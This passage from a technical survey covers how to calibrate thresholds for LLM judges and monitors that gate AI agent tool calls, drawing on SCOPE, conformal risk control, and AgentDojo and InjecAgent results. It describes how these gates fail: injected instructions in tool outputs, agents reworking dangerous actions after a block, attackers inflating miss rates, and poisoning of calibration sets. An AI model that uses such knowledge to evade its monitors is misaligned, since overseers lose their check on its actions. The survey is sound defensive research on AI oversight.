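The hand-set rule met the 10% target in one of twelve combinations of judge and benchmark. A threshold tuned on the labelled cases without the −1 margin missed the target in all twelve, though by 0.3 percentage points or less in nine.

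SCOPE kept up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as this tuned threshold. The gain comes from SCOPE's use of two-order entropy, where the tuned threshold used a single call's token probability. The −1 in SCOPE's rule can't explain the gain because it can only make a threshold stricter.

The comparison with Trust or Escalate is also uneven. On MT-Bench, Trust or Escalate kept 17% to 23% of verdicts and SCOPE kept 25% to 54%, but Trust or Escalate had to meet a stronger guarantee. Badshah and colleagues also ran Trust or Escalate with a confidence score based on five votes. That score can take only three values, so the threshold could do little more than accept unanimous verdicts. Jung and colleagues originally averaged probabilities instead, which allows much finer thresholds.

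The safety results are the most relevant to a gate and the least encouraging. On PKU-SafeRLHF, SCOPE met the target only by abstaining on 80% to 86% of comparisons. For the 7B judge, the error rate averaged 9.5% across splits with a standard deviation of 3.9 points, so many splits must have exceeded 10%. Some of that spread is noise from the test half, which contained only about 140 accepted verdicts, but the average is still not an upper limit on the error rate an operator would get from a single calibration set.

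Halving the permitted error (α) can greatly reduce the share of verdicts a judge keeps. On MT-Bench, Llama-3.1-70B kept 54% of its verdicts at α = 0.10 and 7% at α = 0.05.

A few hundred labels gave most of the benefit, with the same judge keeping 50% of its verdicts on MT-Bench after calibration on 200 labelled pairs and 55% after calibration on 1,000. Label quality mattered more than the number of labels. When Badshah and colleagues flipped 5% of the calibration labels at random, the share of verdicts kept fell from 55% to 15%, and the true error rate fell to 5%. Random labelling mistakes make SCOPE too cautious because they look like errors by the judge. Mistakes that the labeller and the judge share would loosen the threshold instead. For example, if both overlook the same kind of data theft, SCOPE would count the judge's verdict as correct.

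### Moving a threshold to another benchmark

Badshah and colleagues also calibrated each judge on one benchmark and tested it on another, still aiming for an error rate of at most 10%. Each cell shows the range of error rates across the four judges.

| Calibrated on | Tested on MT-Bench | Tested on RewardBench | Tested on Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 9.8–10.0% | 3.5–5.3% | 7.9–9.9% |
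| RewardBench | 15.7–19.3% | 9.8–9.9% | 14.9–20.3% |
| Chatbot Arena | 9.9–12.2% | 3.8–6.7% | 9.8–10.0% |

RewardBench is the easiest of the three, and thresholds set on it allowed up to twice the permitted errors on the other two. In the worst case, Qwen2.5-32B was wrong on only 11% of RewardBench pairs, so a threshold that accepted 98% of its verdicts met the target. The same threshold also accepted 98% on Chatbot Arena, where the judge was wrong on 21% of pairs, so it filtered out few of the errors.

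Thresholds from harder benchmarks were too cautious on easier ones. Qwen2.5-32B kept 67% of its RewardBench verdicts with the MT-Bench threshold and 98% with RewardBench's own. When a gate hands uncertain cases to people, they will notice the extra work caused by a threshold that is too cautious, but not the errors let through by one that is too loose. An operator who must borrow labels should therefore prefer cases that are harder than the gate's own traffic, although the operator needs some labels from that traffic to know which cases are harder.

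These tests used the same judge on different tasks. Each judge always had its own threshold, so the tests don't support reusing a threshold chosen for one provider's model on another provider's model.

### Later versions

Several papers from 2026 try to fix weaknesses in these methods. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, found that higher confidence from simulated annotators does not always mean fewer errors. They trained a small neural network on about 3,000 extra examples per dataset to rank the judge's correct verdicts above its wrong ones. At a target of 85% agreement, the network raised the share of successful splits in one cascade from 90.8% to 94.8% on AlpacaEval, a set of answers to instructions. On HH-RLHF, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness, the share rose from 46.9% to 51.6%, still far below the 90% that the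 guarantee calls for.

Jin and colleagues blame such failures on poorly ordered confidence scores. That explanation seems to conflict with the theory, because fixed sequence testing is valid in any fixed order, and a bad order should only reduce the number of accepted verdicts. Whatever the cause, an operator should check the error rate on fresh labelled cases instead of relying on the proof. The network would also be slow in a gate, because its inputs are the judge's answers under every subset of each simulated annotator's five examples, which takes 155 prompts per case for five annotators.

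Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, extend the guarantee from two candidate answers to as many as 20 by first using conformal prediction to make a shortlist. With ten candidates, their method met its target in 90% to 97% of splits, compared with 48% to 79% for single-stage versions. The shortlist is less relevant to gates, which choose among only a few verdicts, than the paper's finding that cascades mixing judges from different model families, such as Mistral, DeepSeek and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, met the target as reliably as a cascade from one family. Each judge in the mixed cascades had its own calibrated threshold.

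*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a later paper by SCOPE's developers, returns to a high-probability bound. Its judge decides whether a single answer is correct, which is closer to a gate's task than choosing the better of two answers. If the judge is uncertain, it searches the web and tries again, and it abstains only if it is still uncertain. A gate's judge could look up an unfamiliar package or destination in the same way before interrupting anyone.

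This design needs two thresholds, one before the search and one after it. The bound holds for any pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the main version of the method tries many pairs and keeps the one that accepts the most verdicts, which makes it more likely that an unsafe pair passes by luck. A conservative version divides δ by the number of pairs. With 1,000 possible values for each threshold, there are a million pairs, so at α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, a pair with no errors would need 160 accepted verdicts to pass instead of 29.

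### Why the bound can mislead a safety gate

All these methods limit errors among accepted verdicts. That target is sensible for comparing two answers in random order, because a judge that always picks the first answer is wrong about half the time. It is less suitable for agent actions, since nearly all of them are harmless and a judge that always answers "harmless" is rarely wrong.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, and a judge rates every action harmless with full confidence. The judge misses every dangerous action, but its error rate is only 1%, so SCOPE would accept all its verdicts at a limit of 10% (α = 0.1). With 1,000 labelled actions, ten of them dangerous, the sum is 10 − 100 = −90, well below the required maximum of −1. Even at α = 0.01, SCOPE would allow the judge to miss eight of the ten dangerous actions, as long as the gate accepted at least 900 verdicts.

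Badshah and colleagues report a mild version of this. Skywork-Critic, a specialised judge, was wrong on 9.6% of RewardBench pairs, just under the 10% limit, and SCOPE kept 99.6% of its verdicts. When a judge's overall error rate is already below α, no verdicts need to be filtered out to meet the limit.

Lowering α helps only if the operator knows the base rate of dangerous actions. If 1% of actions are dangerous and the gate should miss at most a tenth of them, at most about 0.1% of the actions it allows can be dangerous, so α must be about 0.001. Even with no errors, SCOPE would then need 1,000 accepted verdicts and Trust or Escalate about 2,300. If the base rate later fell below 0.1%, a gate that allowed everything would meet the limit again.

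The bound is better suited to deciding which of the judge's alarms to act on. AgentTrust uses τ for this, so an operator could set τ by applying Trust or Escalate to the alarms alone, instead of by hand. This would limit the share of accepted alarms that are false. But when AgentTrust ignores an alarm, the rules' verdict stands, and the action may run without anyone seeing it. On ordinary traffic, where most alarms may be false, perhaps no threshold would meet the limit. The calibration would then accept no alarms, and the judge would provide no protection. Limiting the miss rate requires labelled dangerous actions, because any number of harmless ones would provide no information about it.

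## Conformal thresholds for tool calls: a test on 23 judges

When nearly all actions are harmless, limiting the judge's overall error rate does little to stop the dangerous ones. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) instead limits the miss rate, using only dangerous actions to set the threshold. Ray tested this method on 23 judges and ran a live agent behind two gates. The results show that the method needs more dangerous examples than most operators have, and that an agent may behave differently once a gate starts blocking it.

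### Calibrating on dangerous actions

The operator collects n dangerous actions, runs the judge on each, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The gate then blocks every action that scores at or above the kth lowest, where

$$k = \left\lfloor (n+1)\,\frac{\delta}{H} \right\rfloor$$

H is the number of steps in an episode, which is one run of the agent on a task. The risk budget δ is the highest acceptable chance that the gate lets a dangerous action through during an episode. (In Trust or Escalate, δ was the chance that calibration picks an unsafe threshold.) If k rounds down to 0, no threshold qualifies and the gate blocks every action.

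With a single step (H = 1), the gate misses a new dangerous action when its score is among the lowest k of the n + 1 scores. If the new action is exchangeable with the n old ones, the usual conformal ranking argument shows that this happens with probability k/(n + 1), which is at most δ. Ties make misses rarer, because the gate blocks an action that scores exactly τ.

The earlier ten-action example has four dangerous actions. With δ = 0.2, k is 1, so τ is the lowest score given to a dangerous action, which is 0.30 for judge A and 0.65 for judge B. Both gates block the same six actions, two of them harmless, even though the judges use different scales. Judge C scores every action 0.40, so its gate blocks all ten. A judge whose scores do not separate dangerous actions from harmless ones therefore produces a gate that is safe but blocks too much to be useful.

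The method needs only a score, so it works with judges whose providers hide token probabilities. Ray asked each model for a whole number from 0 to 100. When the judge changes, the operator runs the new model on the stored dangerous actions and computes a new τ from its scores. The guarantee does not require harmless examples, but the operator needs some to estimate how many false alarms the gate will raise. A threshold set from harmless examples would bound the false-alarm rate but not the miss rate.

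Ray's rule is a case of conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). The general method picks the most permissive threshold for which

$$\frac{\text{misses among the } n \text{ examples} + 1}{n+1} \le \text{permitted miss rate}$$

The extra 1 counts the next dangerous action as a miss in advance. The proof requires that moving the threshold in one direction can only add errors. Misses meet this condition because raising τ never catches an action that a lower τ let through. SCOPE's error rate does not meet it. For losses that violate the condition, Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an example in which their rule's expected loss comes arbitrarily close to the maximum.

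### How many dangerous examples the rule needs

Even a judge that catches every dangerous example needs k to be at least 1, which means

$$\frac{1}{n+1} \le \frac{\delta}{H}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{H}{\delta} - 1$$

For δ = 0.05, that is 19 dangerous examples for one step and 199 for ten. These sample sizes guarantee the miss rate only on average across calibration sets. With 19 examples and no ties, the gate's true miss rate is above 5% for 38% (0.95¹⁹) of the calibration sets an operator might draw. A stricter bound, of the kind Trust or Escalate gives, could hold for 95% of calibration sets. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) gives the minimum sample size for such a bound, which here is ln 0.05 / ln(1 − δ/H), rounded up.

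| Risk budget δ | Steps H | Dangerous examples, average guarantee | Dangerous examples, 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | 9 | 29 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 19 | 59 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 199 | 598 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 1,999 | 5,990 |

If 1% of an agent's actions are dangerous, an operator must label about 20,000 randomly chosen actions to find 199 dangerous ones. Setting separate thresholds for different kinds of action multiplies that number. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), for example, calibrates separately for each role that an argument plays in a tool call, so each role needs its own examples.

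The division by H comes from the union bound. The chance of at least one miss in an episode is no greater than the sum of the chances at each step. This holds even if the steps are related, but it is conservative. Ray's proof multiplies the miss rate by the expected number of dangerous proposals in an episode, then replaces that number with H, as if every step were dangerous. If operators knew that episodes contain at most one dangerous proposal on average, they would not need to divide δ, and 19 examples would be enough for an episode of any length. They would have to measure that average with the gate running, because a blocked agent may try again.

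Ray also gives a version that avoids the division by calibrating on whole episodes. Each episode contributes one score, the lowest among its dangerous actions, so for δ = 0.05 the operator needs 19 labelled episodes regardless of length. But if dangerous proposals are rare, appearing in only 1% of episodes for example, a gate that allows everything already keeps the share of unsafe episodes below 5%. Calibrating only on episodes that contain a dangerous proposal would fix this.

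### Results for 23 judges

Ray's main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle tasks such as email and bank payments while attackers plant instructions in the data the agents read. The 97 user tasks were the harmless cases and the 35 attacker goals were the dangerous ones. The judges saw instruction strings, not full tool calls with their arguments and history, so the test measures how well a judge can recognize an attacker's goal from its wording, which is only part of what a gate must do.

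The 23 judges included open models, closed models and dedicated guards. Their AUCs ranged from 0.660 to 0.858, and larger models did not consistently do better. Ray used Gemma-2-9B, with an AUC of 0.813, as the reference. No judge was detectably better than it, but with 132 items the typical comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.10 or more.

To test calibration, Ray split the items in half 500 times, setting τ on one half and measuring errors on the other. Each half had 17 or 18 of the 35 dangerous examples. At δ = 0.05, even 18 examples give (18 + 1) × 0.05 = 0.95, which rounds down to k = 0, so all 23 gates blocked everything. The sample was so small that a perfect judge would have had the same result. With 19 dangerous examples, k would have been 1.

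One more example would not have produced a usable gate, however. At δ = 0.10, the same halves give k = 1, so τ is the lowest dangerous score. With this τ, Gemma-2-9B's gate missed 1% of the dangerous instructions and raised false alarms on 78% of the harmless ones (95% interval 66% to 90%). At δ = 0.05 with 19 examples, τ would again be the lowest dangerous score, so the false-alarm rate would be about as high. For ten steps, τ would be the lowest of 199 scores and probably lower still. Ray is right that the block-everything result disappears with larger benchmarks, but a gate that blocks 78% of harmless requests is hardly more useful than one that blocks everything.

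Gemma's miss rate was also well below the roughly 5% that k = 1 should give with 17 or 18 distinct scores. This is probably due to ties, because judges asked for a whole number tend to reuse a few values, and the gate blocks every action tied with the threshold, including harmless ones.

At the other three risk budgets, one judge's gate still blocked everything. The observed miss rate was within the target for all 68 remaining combinations of judge and budget, but for 42 of them the sample was too small to rule out a true rate above the target.

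Some of the attacker goals look like ordinary requests, which makes them hard to score from wording alone. A bank transfer is harmless if the user asked for it but dangerous if the instruction came from a web page. Ray tested whether judges can use the source of an instruction by building 123 pairs of cases with identical actions and text, which differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool's output. A judge with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version the higher score in 116 pairs, scored both versions the same in six and got one wrong. A 3-billion-parameter judge tied on 108 pairs, and a 0.5-billion-parameter judge tied on all of them. The cases are artificial, but the results suggest that a capable judge with the full context could do much better than the AgentDojo scores imply.

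Ray's smaller tests support the same conclusion. One used 60 curated actions written out as tool calls. Others used InjecAgent, which covers attacks planted in tool outputs, and AgentHarm, which compares openly harmful agent tasks with benign ones. The table shows results at δ = 0.10.

| Test set | Judge | AUC | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated tool calls | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.53 | 0% | 100% |
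| Curated tool calls | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.92 | 7% | 58% |
| Curated tool calls | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.98 | 6% | 3% |
| AgentDojo instructions | Gemma-2-9B | 0.81 | 1% | 78% |
| InjecAgent | Gemma-2-9B | 0.92 | 7% | 56% |
| InjecAgent | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.92 | 7% | 25% |
| AgentHarm | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.85 | 3% | 78% |
| AgentHarm | GPT-4o mini | 0.93 | 5% | 44% |

On the curated calls, the 7B judge met the target with almost no false alarms, so the rule does not force a high false-alarm rate. The rate depends on how low the judge scores the dangerous actions it finds least suspicious, because those scores set τ. Judges with the same AUC can therefore have different false-alarm rates. Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B had the same AUC on InjecAgent, but Gemma's false-alarm rate was more than twice as high. InjecAgent supplied only 17 harmless cases, so that gap is a rough estimate.

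### Gates in front of a running agent

Ray then put a gate in front of an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B and ran the agent through AgentDojo's tasks under attack, with 949 episodes per condition. These runs show how a gate affects a working agent. They do not test conformal calibration, because Ray set the thresholds by hand, at 0.5 for a 3B judge and 0.7 for a 7B judge.

| Gate | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
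|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 (4.7%) | 0% | 25.4% |
| 7B judge, τ = 0.7 | 30 (3.2%) | 12% | 24.3% |
| 3B judge, τ = 0.5 | 4 (0.4%) | 78% | 18.0% |

The 3B judge's gate stopped most attacks, but it did so by blocking 78% of all calls. The 7B judge's smaller reduction in successful attacks could be due to chance (p = 0.09). In the 560 episodes set in an office workspace, no attack succeeded even without a gate. The 3B judge's gate still blocked 85% of the calls there and cut task completion from 26% to 16%.

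A judge could score well on the instruction test and still fail to reduce attacks. Ray also tried Gemma-2-9B as the judge, at thresholds from 0.90 to 0.98, on the banking tasks and on a set based on the chat service Slack. No threshold significantly reduced attacks on either set. On banking, the gate blocked 35% of calls at its strictest setting, but attacks fell only from 12 to 9.

In a separate run of 389 episodes, Ray compared outcomes for the same task and attack with and without a gate. With the 3B judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and five succeeded only with it. With the 7B judge, the counts were 29 and 22. Ray regards the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changed the agent's later actions.

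The data do not support so strong a conclusion. The agent's behaviour also varied between runs without a gate. On the same 389 combinations, 45 attacks succeeded in the first ungated run and 38 in the second, so at least seven outcomes changed for reasons unrelated to gating. That is more than the five attributed to the 3B judge's gate. Comparing two ungated runs episode by episode would show how many such changes to expect by chance.

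### Why blocking breaks exchangeability

A simple model shows how blocking can make a threshold fail, so Ray's argument does not depend on those five episodes. Suppose 40% of an agent's first proposals score high, and 80% of those are dangerous. The other 60% score low, and 20% of those are dangerous. A gate that blocks high-scoring proposals seems to let a dangerous action through in 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% of episodes.

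But a blocked agent makes a second proposal. After a blocked high score, 60% of these proposals are dangerous but score low, so the gate allows them. Since 40% of episodes have a blocked high score, this adds 0.4 × 0.6 = 24 percentage points. The true share of unsafe episodes is therefore 36%, three times the estimated 12%.

The second proposals break exchangeability. In this model, they never appear in the logs of an ungated agent, because an allowed first proposal ends the episode. An operator who calibrates on these logs therefore has no examples of a dangerous action reworked after a block, and collecting more such logs does not help. Ray proves that two agents can produce identical ungated logs and identical judge scores, yet need different amounts of blocking to stay safe.

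A gate with memory, which bases its decisions partly on earlier inputs, can block fewer harmless proposals. In the same model, with δ = 0.05, the best gate with a single fixed threshold blocks 1.14 harmless proposals per episode on average, while the best gate with memory blocks 0.55. To design a gate with memory, the operator has to know how the agent responds to being blocked, and can learn this only from runs with a gate in place.

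Calibrating on an agent that is already gated helps, but a new threshold may change the agent's behaviour again. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study this loop in general, for example when a lender's approvals affect who later defaults. They describe the feedback's strength by a number L, roughly how far the data shift for a given change in the deployed model. If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee both valid error rates and informative output in every such setting. If L is below 1, a guarantee is possible, but it needs about 1/(1 − L)² times as much data, which is 4 times as much at L = 0.5 and 100 times as much at L = 0.9.

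Their method retrains and redeploys until the system settles, then calibrates on fresh data from the final version. For a gate, the operator would label the dangerous proposals made under the current threshold, recompute τ, and repeat until τ stops changing. Each round needs its own dangerous examples. Ray's experiments do not measure L, so they don't show how many rounds or examples an agent gate would need.

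### Attackers

An attacker can break exchangeability on purpose. In Ray's tests, manipulated input raised the miss rate at a fixed threshold for 8 of 11 judges.

If an attacker can raise the miss rate at each step by at most η, the bound on unsafe episodes grows from δ to δ + Hη. The operator can restore the original bound by calibrating to δ/H − η, but this requires a proven upper limit on η, and testing a few attacks gives only a lower limit. With δ = 0.05 and ten steps, an η of only half a percentage point lowers the calibration target to zero, so the gate has to block everything.

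### Adjusting the threshold during use

Adaptive conformal inference drops the assumption of exchangeability and corrects the threshold as errors come in. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, update a working error level α_t after every case:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

Here α is the target error rate, err_t is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size, which they set to 0.005. Applied to misses, the method would update α_t after each dangerous action and set τ so that a share α_t of the known dangerous scores falls below it. With α = 0.05, each miss lowers α_t by 0.00475, making the gate stricter, and each catch raises it by 0.00025, loosening the gate slightly. These changes balance when the gate misses one dangerous action in 20.

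The long-run error rate approaches α however the data change, even if an agent or attacker reacts to the gate. After T updates starting from α, the gap is at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)+\gamma}{\gamma T}$$

With the values above, the bound is about 191/T, so it guarantees a miss rate within one percentage point of the target only after about 19,100 dangerous actions with known labels. Convergence may be faster in practice, but the guarantee covers only the long-run average, and a single early miss could leak a customer database.

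Gibbs and Candès tested the method on predictions of stock-market volatility. It kept the error rate close to 10% through the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed setting failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae. In the stock market, the true volatility is available every day for free. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) notes that methods of this kind typically assume that the true label arrives at every step.

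A gate rarely gets that label. If it allows an action, a theft may go unnoticed for months or forever. A blocked action never runs, so someone has to investigate to learn whether it was dangerous. Recording err = 0 for every action without a reported incident would be worse than not updating at all. With no reports, α_t would rise from 0.05 to 0.30 after 1,000 actions and reach 1 after 3,800, at which point the gate would let nearly everything through.

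In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) tested adaptive thresholds on language models that extract information and answer questions. The system received error feedback only on the answers it released. Under gradual drift, adaptation cut the number of settings that exceeded their error limit from 15 of 25 to one. After a move to a different dataset, both the fixed and adaptive thresholds exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 tests, and none of seven step sizes helped.

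Those moves were very demanding, because the models' average error on the new datasets was at least 40% and the limit was 10%. The update rule as printed would also loosen the threshold after an error, though this may be a misprint, given the good results under drift. Kotte provides firmer evidence, proving that no method that releases anything can guarantee the limit if the system sees errors only on the answers it releases and the data can change arbitrarily. An agent gate usually gets less feedback still, since it may not learn about errors even on the actions it allows.

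Random review would supply some of the missing labels. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) designed a method that learns only from randomly chosen cases labelled by a person or a stronger model. They tested it on a small classifier that sorted prompts into "safe" or one of 13 kinds of risk. The output was a set of possible labels, meant to be small while including the right one. With labels for about 5% of the prompts, the method did only slightly worse than adaptive conformal inference with labels for all of them.

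The formal guarantee is much weaker than that result. With the 6,404 adversarial prompts and 32 candidate thresholds in this comparison, it allows the share of correct sets to fall 25 percentage points below the chosen level. Reducing that gap to one percentage point would take about 105 million prompts. The guarantee also assumes a stream of cases fixed in advance, so it does not cover an agent that changes its proposals after one is blocked.

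The larger obstacle for a gate is that the method, like SCOPE, limits errors over all cases, and nearly all cases are harmless. An operator could instead calibrate the miss rate on randomly reviewed actions, because these include actions that the gate would have allowed. But if 1% of actions are dangerous and people review a random 5% of all actions, 10,000 actions yield about five dangerous examples. Collecting the 199 examples needed for ten-step episodes at δ = 0.05 would take about 400,000 actions.

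## Setting the threshold from a false-alarm budget: two agent tests

Dangerous actions are too rare for most operators to collect, but harmless ones are plentiful, and an operator can set τ from those alone. The operator decides what share of harmless actions the gate may flag, runs the judge on a sample of them, and sets τ just high enough to stay within that share. This method doesn't guarantee a limit on how many dangerous actions the gate misses.

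Six actions in the ten-action example are harmless. If the gate may flag one of them, we set τ just above the second-highest harmless score, which is 0.40 for judge A and 0.70 for judge B. Both gates then flag the same four actions, three of which are dangerous. Judge C gives every action 0.40, so we set its τ just above 0.40 and its gate flags nothing, whereas under a miss-rate limit it blocked everything. With a false-alarm budget, a poor judge can therefore produce a gate that lets attacks through without any visible sign that it is failing.

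Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, note that setting the threshold τ from harmless cases fixes the false-alarm rate, however common misuse is. Attacks hidden in the sample would push τ too high, but only the top scores affect τ, so a person can check actions from the highest score down and stop after finding enough harmless ones.

### Three alarms in 192

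*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* set the threshold τ just above the fourth-highest of 192 harmless scores. At most three scores can then exceed it, a false-alarm rate of 1.6%, or 156 alarms per 10,000 harmless actions. The 95% confidence interval for 3 in 192 is 0.3% to 4.5%, or about 32 to 450 alarms per 10,000.

Even 156 is slightly too low as a forecast, because it comes from the same scores used to set τ. By the conformal ranking argument, a new harmless score has a 4 in 193 chance of exceeding τ, which gives 207 alarms per 10,000.

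Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives an upper limit for a threshold at the r-th highest of m independent harmless scores. With 95% confidence,

$$\text{true false-alarm rate} \le B^{-1}_{0.95}(r,\; m-r+1)$$

where the right-hand side is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution, a standard spreadsheet function. For r = 4 and m = 192, it is 4.0%. An operator who wants to promise 1.6% would have to put τ at the highest of the 192 scores. The smallest usable sample is 59 harmless cases for a 5% budget and 299 for a 1% budget.

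The operator must also choose whether the budget applies to each action or to each run. Gao calculates that a 5% false-alarm rate per step gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent steps. At 1.6% per action, more than half of harmless 50-action runs would contain an alarm. To limit alarms per run, the operator can set the threshold using only the highest score from each harmless run. False alarms also accumulate across detectors. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a fraud test for agents that spend money, found that seven detectors with a 10% budget each would send 47% of cases to review, so it applies the budget to their combined score.

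### When too many scores tie

Some judges cannot meet a false-alarm budget because they give too many harmless cases the top score. Pramod and colleagues had language models rate conversations from 1 to 10 and allowed false alarms on 10% of harmless ones. One judge, based on the open-weight model Gemma 4, rated the intent of the tasks across the whole conversation. On a test of instructions planted in tool outputs, even its strictest threshold flagged 63% of harmless conversations. When the prompt asked the same model to rate the agent's current action instead, it caught 99.7% of attacks within the budget.

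A strict rule for ties can also keep a gate from ever triggering. In *PrefixGuard* (2026), which predicts failures during an agent's run, 25 of 48 monitors with a 10% false-alarm budget raised no alert on any test run. Successful runs had reached the highest risk level so often that τ had to be set above it. The method worked in some cases, such as one benchmark where a monitor caught 84% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 8.8%.

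The choice of harmless cases matters too. Pramod and colleagues tested judges on conversations in which the agent refused a harmful request as soon as the danger became clear. Most judges that rated the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations. An operator whose sample contains only routine work would not anticipate these false alarms.

### One classifier, two agents

The frozen text classifier in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, described earlier, flags replies that resemble the records an agent has read. It is meant to catch agents that pass on instructions planted in those records. The two agents, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, each wrote 192 harmless email replies for setting the threshold τ and 192 more for testing it. The test replies used new request templates and differently formatted records.

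Each agent also faced 72 attacks. An attack succeeded if two later agents both followed the instruction that the first agent had passed on. This happened 19 times with Luna and never with Sol.

| Agent | Threshold | Successful attacks caught | False alarms on new harmless replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 0.5 | 11 of 19 (58%) | 70 of 192 (36%) |
| Luna | From harmless scores | 1 of 19 (5%) | 15 of 192 (8%) |
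| Sol | 0.5 | No successful attacks | 98 of 192 (51%) |
| Sol | From harmless scores | No successful attacks | 69 of 192 (36%) |

The new thresholds raised no alarms on the replies used to set them, although the rule permitted three. That can happen only if the four highest scores were equal. On the test replies, Luna's false-alarm rate was about 780 per 10,000 harmless replies, five times the budget of 156 (1.6%). Sol's was about 3,600 per 10,000, or 23 times the budget.

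The 192 replies were not independent, which is part of the problem, because they came from only 24 request templates. If replies to the same template score alike, the effective sample size is closer to 24, and even zero false alarms in 24 cases would be consistent with a true rate of up to 12%. That could explain Luna's 8% but not Sol's 36%.

The new templates or record formats must account for much of the rest. In an earlier run that used the same templates to set and test τ, the gate raised no false alarms on the test replies, but it also caught none of the 13 successful attacks. The later run changed both the templates and the formats, so the results cannot separate their effects.

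The difference between the agents probably comes from how many tasks each one completed. Half of the harmless tasks asked for a quotation or for the reuse of a template, which produces text that resembles the records. Sol completed 93 of these 96 tasks and Luna completed 30, and at τ = 0.5 the classifier flagged all the completed ones. Upgrading to a more reliable agent can therefore raise the false-alarm rate even if the new agent is safer.

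A better threshold would not have fixed this classifier. Its AUC for telling Luna's 19 successful attacks from harmless replies was 0.64, compared with 0.998 on its original test data, where the labels recorded whether a fixed phrase appeared. A language-model judge that reads the user's request could recognise that the user had asked for a quotation, so these error rates are little evidence of how such judges would perform. But any gate can exceed its false-alarm budget on new tasks, even if it met the budget on earlier ones.

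### Updating τ for a new agent

A cleaner test of a model change keeps the inputs the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, froze linear probes that use a model's hidden states to flag harmful prompts. They set τ for a 1% false-alarm rate, then replaced the model with a newer release or a further-trained version. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the nine tests in one group. In the other group of nine, it at least doubled in two tests and fell by half or more in one. The largest rise was from 1.0% to 15.1%. No AUC in the 18 tests moved by more than 0.006, so a check on AUC alone would have missed the problem.

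Shire and Kim reset τ by running the stored harmless prompts through the new model, which required no new labels. This brought the average false-alarm rate in the first group back to within 4% of its target. But the stored prompts then need protection from tampering, because planting harmful prompts among them raises τ. When the planted prompts made up 1% of the set, the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

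When the agent's model changes, a gate with a language-model judge needs an extra step in which the operator has to run the new agent on harmless tasks, collect its actions and score those. This is because a probe's scores change with the agent's model, but a judge gives a stored action about the same score whichever agent is in use.

The tasks must also match the agent's real work. Gao used 100 harmless cases to set thresholds for monitors of an agent on AgentDojo, with a 10% false-alarm budget. On new tasks, two of the monitors flagged 14 and 15 of 75 harmless cases, or 19% and 20%. If the old and new cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of a result that high would have been about 0.2%. A third monitor had an AUC of 0.92 on single attempts at a task but caught none of 38 attacks at the 5% budget. An operator therefore needs a few known attacks to check that a gate within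 its budget still catches some attacks.

### A judge that missed the only attack

Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, tested a language-model judge that compares each proposed tool call with the user's request. The agent, GPT-5.6 Terra, faced 43 attack scenarios and 52 harmless ones. One attack succeeded without any defence, and the judge did not stop it. With the judge in place, the number of harmless tasks that failed rose from four (7.7%) to six (11.5%).

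Shaw then examined 367 of the judge's decisions. The judge blocked 6% of legitimate calls (about 22) and missed the only malicious one. Its AUC was 0.63. Shaw argues that comparing judges at their default thresholds measures "threshold placement, not discrimination", and recommends choosing τ from a stated false-alarm budget.

Judges A and B, for example, rank the ten actions identically but look very different at τ = 0.5. Yang's comparison of judges without a gate has the same weakness. On the 630 actions, GPT-5.5 missed fewer dangerous actions than Sonnet 4.6 but raised many more false alarms. It may be the better judge, or it may only raise alarms more readily. Comparing the two models' misses at the same false-alarm rate would show which.

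However, a different threshold would not have helped much with Shaw's attack. There was only one malicious call, so an AUC of 0.63 means that at least 37% of legitimate calls scored as high or higher. Any τ low enough to catch the attack would also have flagged those legitimate calls, exceeding any sensible false-alarm budget.

One attack is also far too little evidence to evaluate the judge, and Shaw warns that this makes the analysis underpowered. A judge that catches 95% of attacks would still have a 5% chance of missing any given one. The AUC is just as uncertain, since a second attack with a high score could have raised it above 0.8. The false-alarm rate is much better supported because it comes from 366 legitimate calls. That would be enough to set a 1% budget if the calls were independent, but calls from the same run often are not.

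Shaw found another problem in an older benchmark, which counted every failed harmless task as a false alarm, although some failed because a file was missing or the agent could not use its tools. For a false-alarm budget, the operator should count only the harmless calls that the gate flagged.

### Rewording the judge's policy

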